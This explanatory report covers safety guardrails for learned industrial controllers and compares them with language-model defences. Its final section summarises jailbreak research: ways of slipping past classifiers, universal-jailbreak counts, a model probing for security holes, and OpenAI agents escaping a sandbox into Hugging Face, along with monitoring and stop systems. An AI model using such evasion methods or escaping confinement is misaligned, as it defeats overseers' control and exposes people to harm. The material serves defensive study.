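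An unexpected disturbance can leave even a well-designed filter unable to find a safe action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) handle this case with a second optimization problem that always has a solution. It lets the plan exceed the limits by as little as possible and, under the paper's assumptions, gradually guides the process back to where the original filter works. The robot filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for a safe action for a fixed number of steps and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. In a plant, the designer should specify in advance what happens when the filter finds no safe action. Otherwise the software might send the unsafe proposal to the valve or repeat the last action.

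### When the switch comes too late

A fallback controller can prevent an accident only if it takes over in time. If the level can rise by $v$ metres a minute, the check runs every $T_{\text{check}}$ minutes and the fallback needs $T_{\text{close}}$ minutes to close the valve, the switch has to happen at or below

$$h_{\text{switch}}=3.0-v\,(T_{\text{check}}+T_{\text{close}})$$

Suppose the tank's inflow can reach 0.6 cubic metres a minute, which raises the level by 0.2 m a minute. With a check every minute and a valve that takes two minutes to close, the switch has to happen at 2.4 m, below the normal target. If a fixed limit caps the inflow at 0.3 cubic metres a minute, the level rises by only 0.05 m a minute and the switch can happen at 2.85 m. The fixed limit is the simplest guardrail, and it makes the more complicated switching guardrail practical. More frequent checks or a quicker valve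 would also allow a later switch.

### When the policy relies on its filter

At a level of 2.8 m, the tank's barrier filter changes proposals of 0.3 and 0.6 to the same inflow, 0.28. Both proposals therefore earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer the policy toward the better one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It can slow learning and produce a policy that constantly proposes unsafe actions.

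A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the filter's correction:

$$r'_t=r_t-\beta\,\|\pi(y_t)-u_t\|$$

A proposal of 0.3 then receives a much smaller penalty than one of 0.6. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including tests on real drones, in which this kind of penalty often worked better than a constant penalty or none. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, also train the policy towards the permitted actions. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, they report no violations and rewards at least as high as an unfiltered policy's.

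Researchers disagree about how much this dependence matters. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that a policy may perform badly without its filter, but considers this harmless if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* treats training and running a policy with the same filter as an advantage, because the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that filtering during training need not reduce the policy's final performance.

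In a plant, however, an active filter can still be wrong. Suppose the gauge reads 0.3 m low and the filter has no margin for this error. A policy that always commands the maximum inflow and relies on the filter to limit it will bring the tank close to 3.3 m, while the proportional rule, whose own target is 2.5 m, will stop at 2.8 m. A plant should therefore record how often and by how much the filter changes the policy's actions, and treat an increase in either as a fault.

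### When the fallback uses the same bad sensor

Switching to a PID fallback does not help if it relies on the same stuck level gauge as the learned controller. One remedy is a fallback that does not need the gauge, such as setting the inflow equal to the measured outflow. This keeps the level roughly steady for a while, but errors in the flow meters gradually make it drift.

The stronger remedy is an independent interlock, which for the tank could be a high-level switch with its own sensor and shutoff valve. If the inflow can reach 0.6 cubic metres a minute and the valve takes 15 seconds to close, the level rises by at most 5 cm after the switch trips, so the switch should be set at 2.95 m or lower. The filter's limit has to be lower still, or normal operation could trip the interlock.

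An interlock also allows a smaller safety margin, because the filter then has to cover only common errors, such as a gauge that is a few centimetres out, while the interlock handles rare combinations. The tank can run at its target level again, although there will be occasional shutdowns. Its protection against overflow no longer depends on the policy, the process model or the level gauge.

This arrangement makes testing the interlock especially important. If the filter works well, the level may not reach the switch for years, and a fault in the switch would go unnoticed, as the missing padlock did at Buncefield.

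## Testing a controller before it takes over, and what official guidance asks

An interlock test checks only the last line of protection, so the learned controller and its guardrails need their own tests before the controller takes over a process. Engineers usually run these tests in stages, using more real equipment at each one.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
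| Simulation | The policy | Responses to serious faults and rare combinations | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the control computers and their connections | Delays, lost messages, wrong units, failed handovers | Errors in the simulated process |
| Advisory mode | Also the plant and its sensors | Real sensor faults, unfamiliar conditions, advice that operators reject | The effect of a long series of the policy's own actions |
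| Limited closed loop | Everything, within narrow limits | How the process responds to the policy | Behaviour outside the limits, and rare faults |

CISA recommends a similar order. Testing should start on purpose-built equipment, where rough models allow quick repeats, and then move to more realistic systems. The controller should go onto the working plant only after enough testing elsewhere.

The first two stages use a simulated process, so engineers can safely inject dangerous faults and switch the guardrails off. Running the same faults with and without the guardrails shows how much of the safety comes from the policy itself, something that years of good operation at Yokkaichi could not reveal.

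In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the plant's real control computer receives artificial sensor signals from a simulated process and sends its commands to the simulation. Suppose the example tank's gauge sends a signal that covers 0 to 5 m, but someone has configured the computer for 0 to 4 m. Every reading is then 20% too low. The policy steers the reading to 2.5 m, and the true level settles at 3.125 m, above the 3.0 m limit. A simulator that passes the level straight to the policy in metres would not produce this error. Engineers can also unplug the computer that runs the policy and time how long the fallback controller takes to act.

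Advisory mode adds the plant's real readings. It shows how often an anomaly detector raises false alarms and how often a guardrail would have stepped in. But a person chooses each action, so the policy's mistakes rarely build up.

In a limited closed loop, the policy acts on the plant within a narrow range. If the tank's policy may only choose inflows between 0.15 and 0.25 cubic metres a minute, and the outflow stays at 0.2, the level needs at least 20 minutes to rise from its target to the limit, which gives an operator time to step in. Engineers should record what the policy proposed as well as what the valve did, because proposals of 0.25 and 0.6 both produce an inflow of 0.25. They can then widen the range in steps. ENEOS Materials began its 35-day closed-loop trial only after months in advisory mode.

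### What to measure

A single test run can illustrate the main measures. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 2.4 m for 80 minutes. The proportional rule raises the level by 1 cm a minute, so the level reaches 3.2 m by the time the gauge works again.

| Measure | Definition | Result in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any violation | Share of runs that break a limit at least once | Counts as one such run |
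| Size of the worst violations | Largest excess in each run, averaged over the worst 5% of runs | 20 cm |
| Recovery time | Time from the end of the fault until the level stays within 10 cm of its target | 19 minutes |
| Guardrail interventions | Share of actions that a guardrail changes, and by how much | None |
| Performance under faults | Reward or error during faults, compared with normal running | Level 31 cm off target on average, against almost zero |

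The tank's barrier filter never intervenes in this run because it reads the same stuck gauge. A low intervention rate can therefore mean that the policy is behaving well or that the guardrail cannot detect the problem. Engineers can tell the two apart in simulated tests, where the true level is known.

The chance of at least one violation also depends on the length of the run, so a 5% chance per eight-hour shift is far worse than a 5% chance per year. Engineers need many runs to estimate this chance. By much the same calculation as for the Yokkaichi column, they need 59 randomly chosen runs without a violation to rule out a 5% chance with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a 0.1% chance.

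### Searching near the edge of failure

Most random runs are either easy or hopeless for a policy, so they help little in finding where it starts to fail. With the tank's proportional rule, for example, the level exceeds its limit if the gauge reads more than 0.5 m too low. Testers can locate that threshold with runs whose errors are near 0.5 m, but they learn almost nothing about it from runs with an error of 0.1 m.

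*DEPLOY-RL*, published in 2026, uses this idea to decide whether a trained policy may take over. The method begins with a "deployment contract", which lists the stresses that the policy must handle and how likely each one is. It also names a fallback controller. In the experiments, 70% of the contract was normal operation and 30% was stress. Each simulated run under stresses $x$ gets a score:

$$f(x)=1-\Big(0.5\,v+0.3\,c+0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\Big)$$

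Here $v$ is the violation rate, $c$ measures the worst 5% of outcomes, $t_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery time and $H$ is the length of the run. A run fails if it scores below 0.8, and a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

After 50 starting runs, a statistical model predicts the score $\mu(x)$ for untested stresses and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of each prediction. The next run uses the stresses with the highest value of

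$$a(x)=-|\mu(x)-0.8|+\beta\,\sigma(x)+\gamma\,w(x)$$

The first term favours stresses near the boundary between success and failure, and the second favours stresses where the model's predictions are uncertain. The weight $w(x)$ is larger for stresses that are common under the contract. As the search proceeds, $\gamma$ rises from 0.5 to 2, which shifts the search towards common conditions.

### From test runs to a decision

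The search summarizes the policy's weak points, and a small neural network turns this summary into a predicted risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. Because the network may be wrong, the researchers calibrated it on about 500 other policies, running each through fresh scenarios drawn from the contract to check whether it was actually unsafe.

For a safe calibration policy, the recorded error is zero. For an unsafe one, it is $1-\hat p$, which is large if the network thought the policy was safe. The method sorts the 500 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 451st as a safety margin $q$. It then decides as follows:

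- If $\hat p+q\le 0.05$, deploy the policy.
- If $\hat p>0.05$, reject it.
- Otherwise, abstain and use the fallback controller.

Under the method's assumptions, this procedure keeps the chance that a candidate is both deployed and unsafe to at most 10%.

If fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 errors are zero, so the margin $q$ is zero and the calibration adds no caution. The 10% bound still holds, but deploying every candidate would probably have met it too. If at least 50 unsafe policies get a predicted risk below 0.95, $q$ exceeds 0.05 and the method cannot deploy any policy. The network therefore has to identify most unsafe policies with near certainty. Predicting a risk of 0.2 for a policy that fails in a fifth of its scenarios would not be enough.

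### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method on two simulations, the Tennessee Eastman process and a company's model of papermaking with 18 sensors, three actuators and limits on the paper's weight and moisture. The table gives averages over both. Coverage is the share of policies that the method deployed or rejected without abstaining.

| Method | Unsafe share of deployed policies | Coverage | Unsafe share at 85% coverage | Search runs per policy |
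|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEPLOY-RL* | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Boundary search without contract weights | not reported | not reported | 7.2% | 185 |
| Deep ensemble (several networks that vote) | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% | 14.2% | not applicable |

In the main comparison, the method halved the share of unsafe deployments relative to the best alternative and reached a decision more often. Its advantage over a simpler boundary search was smaller. At equal coverage, 4.8% of its deployments were unsafe, against 7.2% for the boundary search, and it used 18% fewer runs. On the Tennessee Eastman process alone, 5.1% of deployed policies were unsafe. Removing any of the three main components raised the unsafe share, to 8.2% without the contract weights, 12.0% without the targeted search and 16.4% without the option to abstain.

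The 152 runs cover only the search of one policy. The researchers consider 500 scenarios per calibration policy enough to keep the safe and unsafe labels accurate, so calibrating with 500 policies adds 250,000 runs. Even the 152 runs would be impractical on a real plant, where they would take ten months because each Tennessee Eastman run covers 48 hours of operation.

When the method abstains, the system is only as safe as the fallback controller that takes over. That fallback is a form of robust MPC, which did worse than the learned policies that the method approved. The experiments used a version with limits 15% tighter than usual, which may have made it safer.

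### What the 10% bound leaves open

A plant manager wants to know how likely a policy is to be unsafe once the method has approved it. The bound covers a different quantity, the chance that a candidate is approved and unsafe. To get from one to the other, divide by the share of candidates approved:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{deployed})\;\le\;\frac{0.10}{P(\text{deployed})}$$

If the method deploys half the candidates, up to 20% of the deployed ones could be unsafe without breaking the bound. If it deploys one in ten, all of the deployed ones could be unsafe. The 4.4% measured in experiments is far better, but it isn't guaranteed.

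The bound also assumes that the new policy comes from the same pool as the calibration policies. The researchers filled their pool with 18 training configurations, each run from 28 random starting points. A plant will more often have a single candidate that engineers adjusted until it did well, perhaps with a different algorithm, which puts it outside the pool. *DEPLOY-RL* lists biased selection of policies as a violation of its assumptions.

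Another assumption is that the stresses follow the contract. The unsafe share rose quickly as conditions departed from it, to 7.2% at a 10% difference and 19.4% at a 30% difference. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% share to 9.2%. Applying the method to a different process without retraining gave an unsafe share of 12–15%.

A deliberate attacker has no reason to follow the contract. Suppose the tank's contract specifies one constant gauge error per run, drawn uniformly between 0.3 m too low and 0.3 m too high. A policy that fails whenever the gauge reads more than 0.27 m too low would fail in 5% of runs, and so would count as safe. An attacker who controls the gauge would choose such an error every time. The search also gives less weight to rare stresses, which makes sense for estimating average risk but not for finding an attacker's best option. Testing against a newly trained adversary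 is a better way to find these failures.

"Safe" has a fairly weak meaning here as well. If $v$, $c$ and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ are all 0.2, the score is exactly 0.8 and the run passes. If $v$ has its usual meaning, the share of time spent outside the limits, a policy could pass after spending a fifth of the run outside them. An approved policy may also fail in one run in 20, which for 48-hour runs is about one failure in 960 hours. For an ordinary control system, HSE accepts no claimed rate lower than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. These rates are not directly comparable, because a failed run need not be dangerous and the contract includes extra stress. Still, approval by this method gives a site no reason to weaken its other protections.

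The researchers acknowledge several of these problems in their limitations section. Changing the weights in the score by 20% moves the unsafe share by about 1.2 percentage points. The search can handle only about five to ten kinds of stress at once, and every guarantee holds only in the simulator. They therefore recommend checking the simulator against the plant, recalibrating regularly and running the policy in shadow mode. They present the method as one gate in a longer process, which seems right. Its most useful feature may be the contract, which requires the plant's owner to write down which faults the controller has to survive.

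### What CISA and its partners recommend

CISA's joint guidance of December 2025 covers the same decision from the operator's side. It creates no legal duties.

CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Where AI does change the control of equipment, the plant should define points at which a person must step in, which could include a safety threshold, a disagreement with another sensor, or a change in the plant's state. For the tank, the policy might act alone while the level is between 2.3 and 2.7 m and need an operator's approval outside that range. This works only if the operator has time to respond.

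The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI performs too poorly, but they give no numbers. Operators could base the thresholds on the measures above. A plant might switch back if guardrails change more than 1% of actions in a day, or if recovery from a routine disturbance takes twice as long as it did in testing.

The failsafe can be conventional automation or manual operation. CISA wants sites to add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, including other instruments and their own senses. Supplier contracts should let the operator switch off AI features, and should require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can take inappropriate actions.

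Adversarial training does not appear in the guidance. CISA lists adversarial inputs among the attacks that operators should include in their threat models, and it recommends regular red teaming, in which testers try to break the system. An operator could follow all of this advice with a controller that had never trained on an adversarial example. The omission is defensible because the guidance is mainly for owners and operators, who often buy their models, but it leaves them to work out what to ask a supplier about training.

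The agencies' recommendation to keep updating models with new plant data conflicts with careful testing, because each update produces an untested policy. They also recommend validating models in simulation before deployment, so each update should go through at least the simulated tests and a period in advisory mode again. If testing a controller takes months, frequent updates are impossible, and operators may be better off with an older policy whose behaviour they know.

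CISA also acknowledges that operators have few standards to rely on. Current international AI standards mostly cover ordinary IT systems, and an AI system may not meet an industrial site's strict safety standards.

### Japan's guideline for plants

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, gives advice specifically for refineries and chemical plants. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the first version came out in November 2020, and the revision added worked examples and explained how the method fits with traditional risk assessment. The ministries wrote the guidelines partly because plant owners were struggling to adopt AI. One owner told them that the company could not trust AI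 with important equipment and hardly needed it for unimportant equipment.

The guideline starts from what the whole system must achieve, derives what the learned component must contribute, and sets requirements for the component's data, training and maintenance. How strict they are depends on the harm a wrong output could cause and the safeguards between the output and the plant. In the table, 0.2 is stricter than 0.1, and 0 means ordinary quality control.

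| Worst result of a wrong output | Output acts directly on the plant | A person confirms the AI's decision | AI only supplies information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing treatment, or damage of ¥10 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or smaller damage | Full assessment (0.2 if people can easily avoid harm) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
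| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full assessment follows the international standards for safety equipment, which grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A function at SIL 1, the lowest level, may fail 1% to 10% of the times the plant needs it. The ministries do not allow a learned component to carry a safety function at SIL 2 or above. If the assessment would require one to do so, engineers have to redesign the system so that something else provides the protection.

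Suppose an overflow of the example tank would cause less than ¥10 million of damage and could scratch someone who could not easily avoid it. A policy that controls the inlet directly needs a full assessment. If an operator confirms each decision, the level is 0.2. A permanently active check that can override the policy lowers this to 0.1, if engineers have designed the check to conventional safety standards. A safety filter that relies on a neural network would probably not qualify. An independent high-level switch and shutoff valve can help even more, because they reduce the harm a wrong output can do. If only an insignificant loss remains possible, the level is 0 even under direct control.

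The table also sets stricter demands once a controller leaves advisory mode. The distillation controller from Yokogawa and JSR fell under the least demanding column when operators still decided whether to use its values. A controller that moves the valves itself falls under the most demanding column, even if its software is identical.

The guideline also requires developers to test an RL controller before start-up, even if it will keep learning in operation. They must verify any simulator that supplies training data, and update the model when equipment or procedures change. Each plant needs its own assessment, even if another plant uses an identical model. The guideline does not count several learned models that check one another as independent protection, because the ministries saw no reliable way to show that such a combination is safer.

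The guideline does not cover cybersecurity, but it does require a model's output for unfamiliar input to resemble its output for similar training data. A test of this requirement could include adversarial examples, but an assessment need not consider an attacker.

### The controller that must recognise unfamiliar conditions

One of the guideline's worked examples is the direct-control system from ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes describes it as a supervised model that learned how the process behaves from past records, rather than as an RL policy. The system chooses settings that balance production against energy use, and its developers aimed to bring alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. Interlocks and safety valves remain in place.

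Testers can check the requirement to warn of an "unknown field" by measuring the share of unfamiliar conditions that the system treats as familiar, but the published summary sets no figure for that share.

Developers can estimate how often a controller fails to warn of unfamiliar conditions by holding back part of the data. They might train the tank's controller on outflows between 0.15 and 0.25 cubic metres a minute and test it on outflows between 0.3 and 0.4, where every missing warning is an error. They also need to count warnings in familiar conditions, since a system that always gave a warning would make no errors on the held-back data. The result applies only to the kind of novelty they held back. A controller that recognises an unusual outflow may still miss a drifting gauge, whose readings look normal.

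### Functional-safety standards in late 2026

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment, such as an interlock, acting correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to safety instrumented systems in the process industries. According to the Japanese ministries, learned software falls under the software part of IEC 61508 even in a process plant, because IEC 61511 refers such software back to that part.

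The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a third edition is nearly complete. IEC registered the final draft of part 2 on 29 May 2026 and has scheduled voting on it to end on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts publication of the new edition in early 2027.

The new edition will cover AI explicitly, but only in part. The draft scope from BSI, Britain's standards body, divides AI software into technology classes. The standard applies to Class I directly, but to Class II only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to IEC, the new requirements on AI, human factors and security in part 1 are limited to hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance.

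TS 22440 was still unfinished in 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists part 1 in its entry *Artificial intelligence* as a project that will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer to requirements for class II software that are not yet final.

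Until then, the main document is the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024). It covers similar topics, but Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that it offers guidance and best practice, not mandatory requirements.

This gap in the rules matters mainly to a company that wants a learned component to perform the safety function itself. It matters less for most learned controllers. If an ordinary interlock protects the process, engineers can design and certify the interlock under the existing standards, whatever kind of controller it supervises. Even the published standards bind a company only where a law, permit or contract requires them.

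### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to the necessary standards first.

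Once they apply, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will come closer to requiring adversarial training than anything in CISA's guidance. Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to withstand faults and attempts at manipulation. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. Adversarial training is one such measure, but a developer could choose input checks instead. The article also names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

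These duties probably won't apply to many learned controllers. The Act's critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in areas such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not mention chemical production, and a controller that only optimises a process may not be a safety component. The European Parliament also narrowed the definition of "safety component" in its amendments.

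Machinery has separate rules under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour can change as they learn. A controller with a fixed policy and a conventional interlock would normally fall outside this requirement. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the 2026 amendment, so the August 2028 date may not apply to machinery.

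In late 2026, most of the legal duties on a chemical plant with a learned controller on one column therefore come from older laws. European law on major accident hazards requires operators of the most dangerous sites to prevent serious accidents and limit their consequences, whatever kind of controller runs the process.

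## How language-model guardrails work and how they compare

A language model is also a learned policy, but it reads text instead of sensor signals. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time or, when it works as an agent, sends commands to other software. Its developers worry more about users who want harmful help, such as with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, than about broken sensors. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets past a model's protections. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a subject, so an attacker can reuse it.

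| Protection | What it changes | Nearest equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The model | A penalty in the reward |
| Training on attack prompts | The model, or a classifier that guards it | Adversarial training of a policy or a detector |
| Input and output classifiers | The text that gets through | An anomaly detector, or a filter on actions |
| Limits on tools and permissions | What an agent's commands can reach | Fixed limits and interlocks |

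Classifiers and permission limits are guardrails outside the model, whereas refusal training changes the model itself. Developers can train either the model or a classifier on attack prompts.

### Refusals and attack prompts

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. It requires no extra computing once the model is in use, but gives little assurance about requests unlike those in the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much refusal training contributes to protecting Anthropic's Claude models. Human testers had written prompts to attack a heavily guarded version of Claude, and the researchers ran a sample of these prompts against versions with fewer protections.

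| Protection | Attack prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to refusal training. The testers were trying to beat the classifiers, often by changing a question until it was barely harmful. This probably explains why even the unprotected model gave harmful answers only 16% of the time. But a second test, on chemical weapons, used only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, and refusal training stopped 14% of those. Every prompt in both tests was an attack, so neither measures how reliably the model refuses a plain harmful request.

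Adversarial training for language models broadly follows the max-min objective used for controllers. Someone searches for the most damaging prompts, and the developer trains against them. Sharma and colleagues automated part of the search by giving descriptions of known jailbreaks to a model without safety training and asking it to invent new ones. They also translated, paraphrased and disguised existing examples, and found that using more kinds of disguise generally made the classifiers more robust. They used all these examples to train the classifiers, not the model the classifiers guard. This evidence therefore mostly concerns strengthening guardrails, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* still lists training the models themselves to resist disguised requests as future work.

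### How a classifier decides

The developer starts with a list of rules in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. One rule might permit explanations of school chemistry, and another might forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers, which the developer uses to train the classifiers. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt. A second estimated, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer partway through.

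Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made a guarded prototype model answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate, and none got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. A cheaper and more lenient version cut the success rate of attacks seeking chemical-weapons answers from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

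The bounty programme also exposed an error that a process engineer would recognise. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. The software around it had gone on sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised the flag, much as a trip can work perfectly while its valve is slow to close. (Anthropic's later summary says that one universal jailbreak did turn up in a bounty programme for the first generation. It may be describing a different programme.)

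Further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in terms that looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so a lightweight first stage decides which conversations need it.

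In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula that turns the guarded model's own internal activity into a score. If $a_t$ is the list of activation values at token $t$, the score averages a weighted sum over the last 16 tokens:

$$z_{\text{probe}}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\big(w^{\mathsf T}a_{t-k}+b\big)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. In use, a running average replaces this sum because it takes less memory. Averaging prevents one odd token from stopping an answer, just as the allowance in the tank's balance check prevents one noisy reading from raising the alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated its activations. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues report about 377,000 operations per token for the probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

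If the probe's score is high enough, the conversation goes to the larger classifier, and the decision depends on both:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A score of zero means even odds that the conversation is harmful. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, so the conversation is rated as probably harmless even though the probe alone rated it as probably harmful.

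Training the probe raised a problem that also arises in batch processes. The label covers the whole conversation, but the probe has to produce a score before the conversation ends. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards even odds. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could score the harmless beginning as harmless without a penalty.

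### Attack success, wrong refusals and cost

The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested with paid attackers. A serious failure is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Cost is relative to the researchers' rebuilt version of the first-generation system.

| System | Cost | Serious failures / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
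|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost of guardrails has clearly fallen. Anthropic says the last system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. Over a month of real traffic, it refused only one in every 2,000 requests, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

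The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between rounds. A more worrying finding, given in a footnote, is that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort, although nobody inside the programme had. The failure rate may therefore be much higher against attackers who are better equipped than the paid volunteers.

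### What independent testers found

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against four companies' models in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways and 500 ways chosen by experts (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

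| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations. Random testing understated the danger, as it did with the tank's gauge error. This time, however, the models and subjects most vulnerable to random combinations were also the most vulnerable to the experts'.

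The two zeros do not rule out successful attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often the strongest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, says that a model with no universal jailbreak in this test "is not certified secure". The UK government's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, although the best guardrails have made attacks take much more effort. The institute measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

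Claude Fable 5 had been offline shortly before the FAR.AI test. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon had found the model would look for security holes if the request resembled routine programming, and that the US government restricted its export. The model came back on 1 July with an extra classifier. The security company F5 reports that this classifier sends suspect requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that by Anthropic's figures it blocks the known technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests. This broader blocking may partly explain Fable 5's good result two weeks later.

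### Limiting what an agent can reach

Unlike classifiers, permission limits work without judging what text means. An agent without a password for the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever its reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several such limits for models in training. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

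These resemble the fixed limits on a valve. A distillation policy can only output a valve position, so it cannot tamper with the stop that limits the valve, but a capable agent writes and runs code, and may find a flaw in the software that confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

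OpenAI therefore also monitors what its agents do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first concern. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the workloads it covers, compared with 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, but the investigators have to examine whole sequences of actions.

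The closest parallel to an interlock is a system that OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with a central service whether that job may continue. The check is outside the researchers' own code, which changes too often to be relied on for a critical protection. If the central service fails, every request for output also fails, just as engineers often design a shutoff valve to close when it loses power.

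The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. The time taken to notice the problem also counts, as it does with the tank's fallback controller. If noticing takes 30 minutes, the 35 seconds add little to the total. With its inlet fully open, the tank would go from its target level to its overflow limit in two and a half minutes.

### Where the two problems differ

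| | Industrial controller | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Numbers with units and physical bounds | Open-ended text, images and files |
| Limit | Often an equation, such as $h_t\le 3.0$ | A rule that a person or another model must interpret |
| Bad cases on record | Few, so developers simulate most of them | Hundreds of thousands of attempts in one test programme |
| Time to act | Milliseconds to minutes, while the process keeps moving | Usually as long as the software can hold back the text |
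| Usual evidence | Proofs under assumptions, and simulations | Measured success rates against particular attacks |

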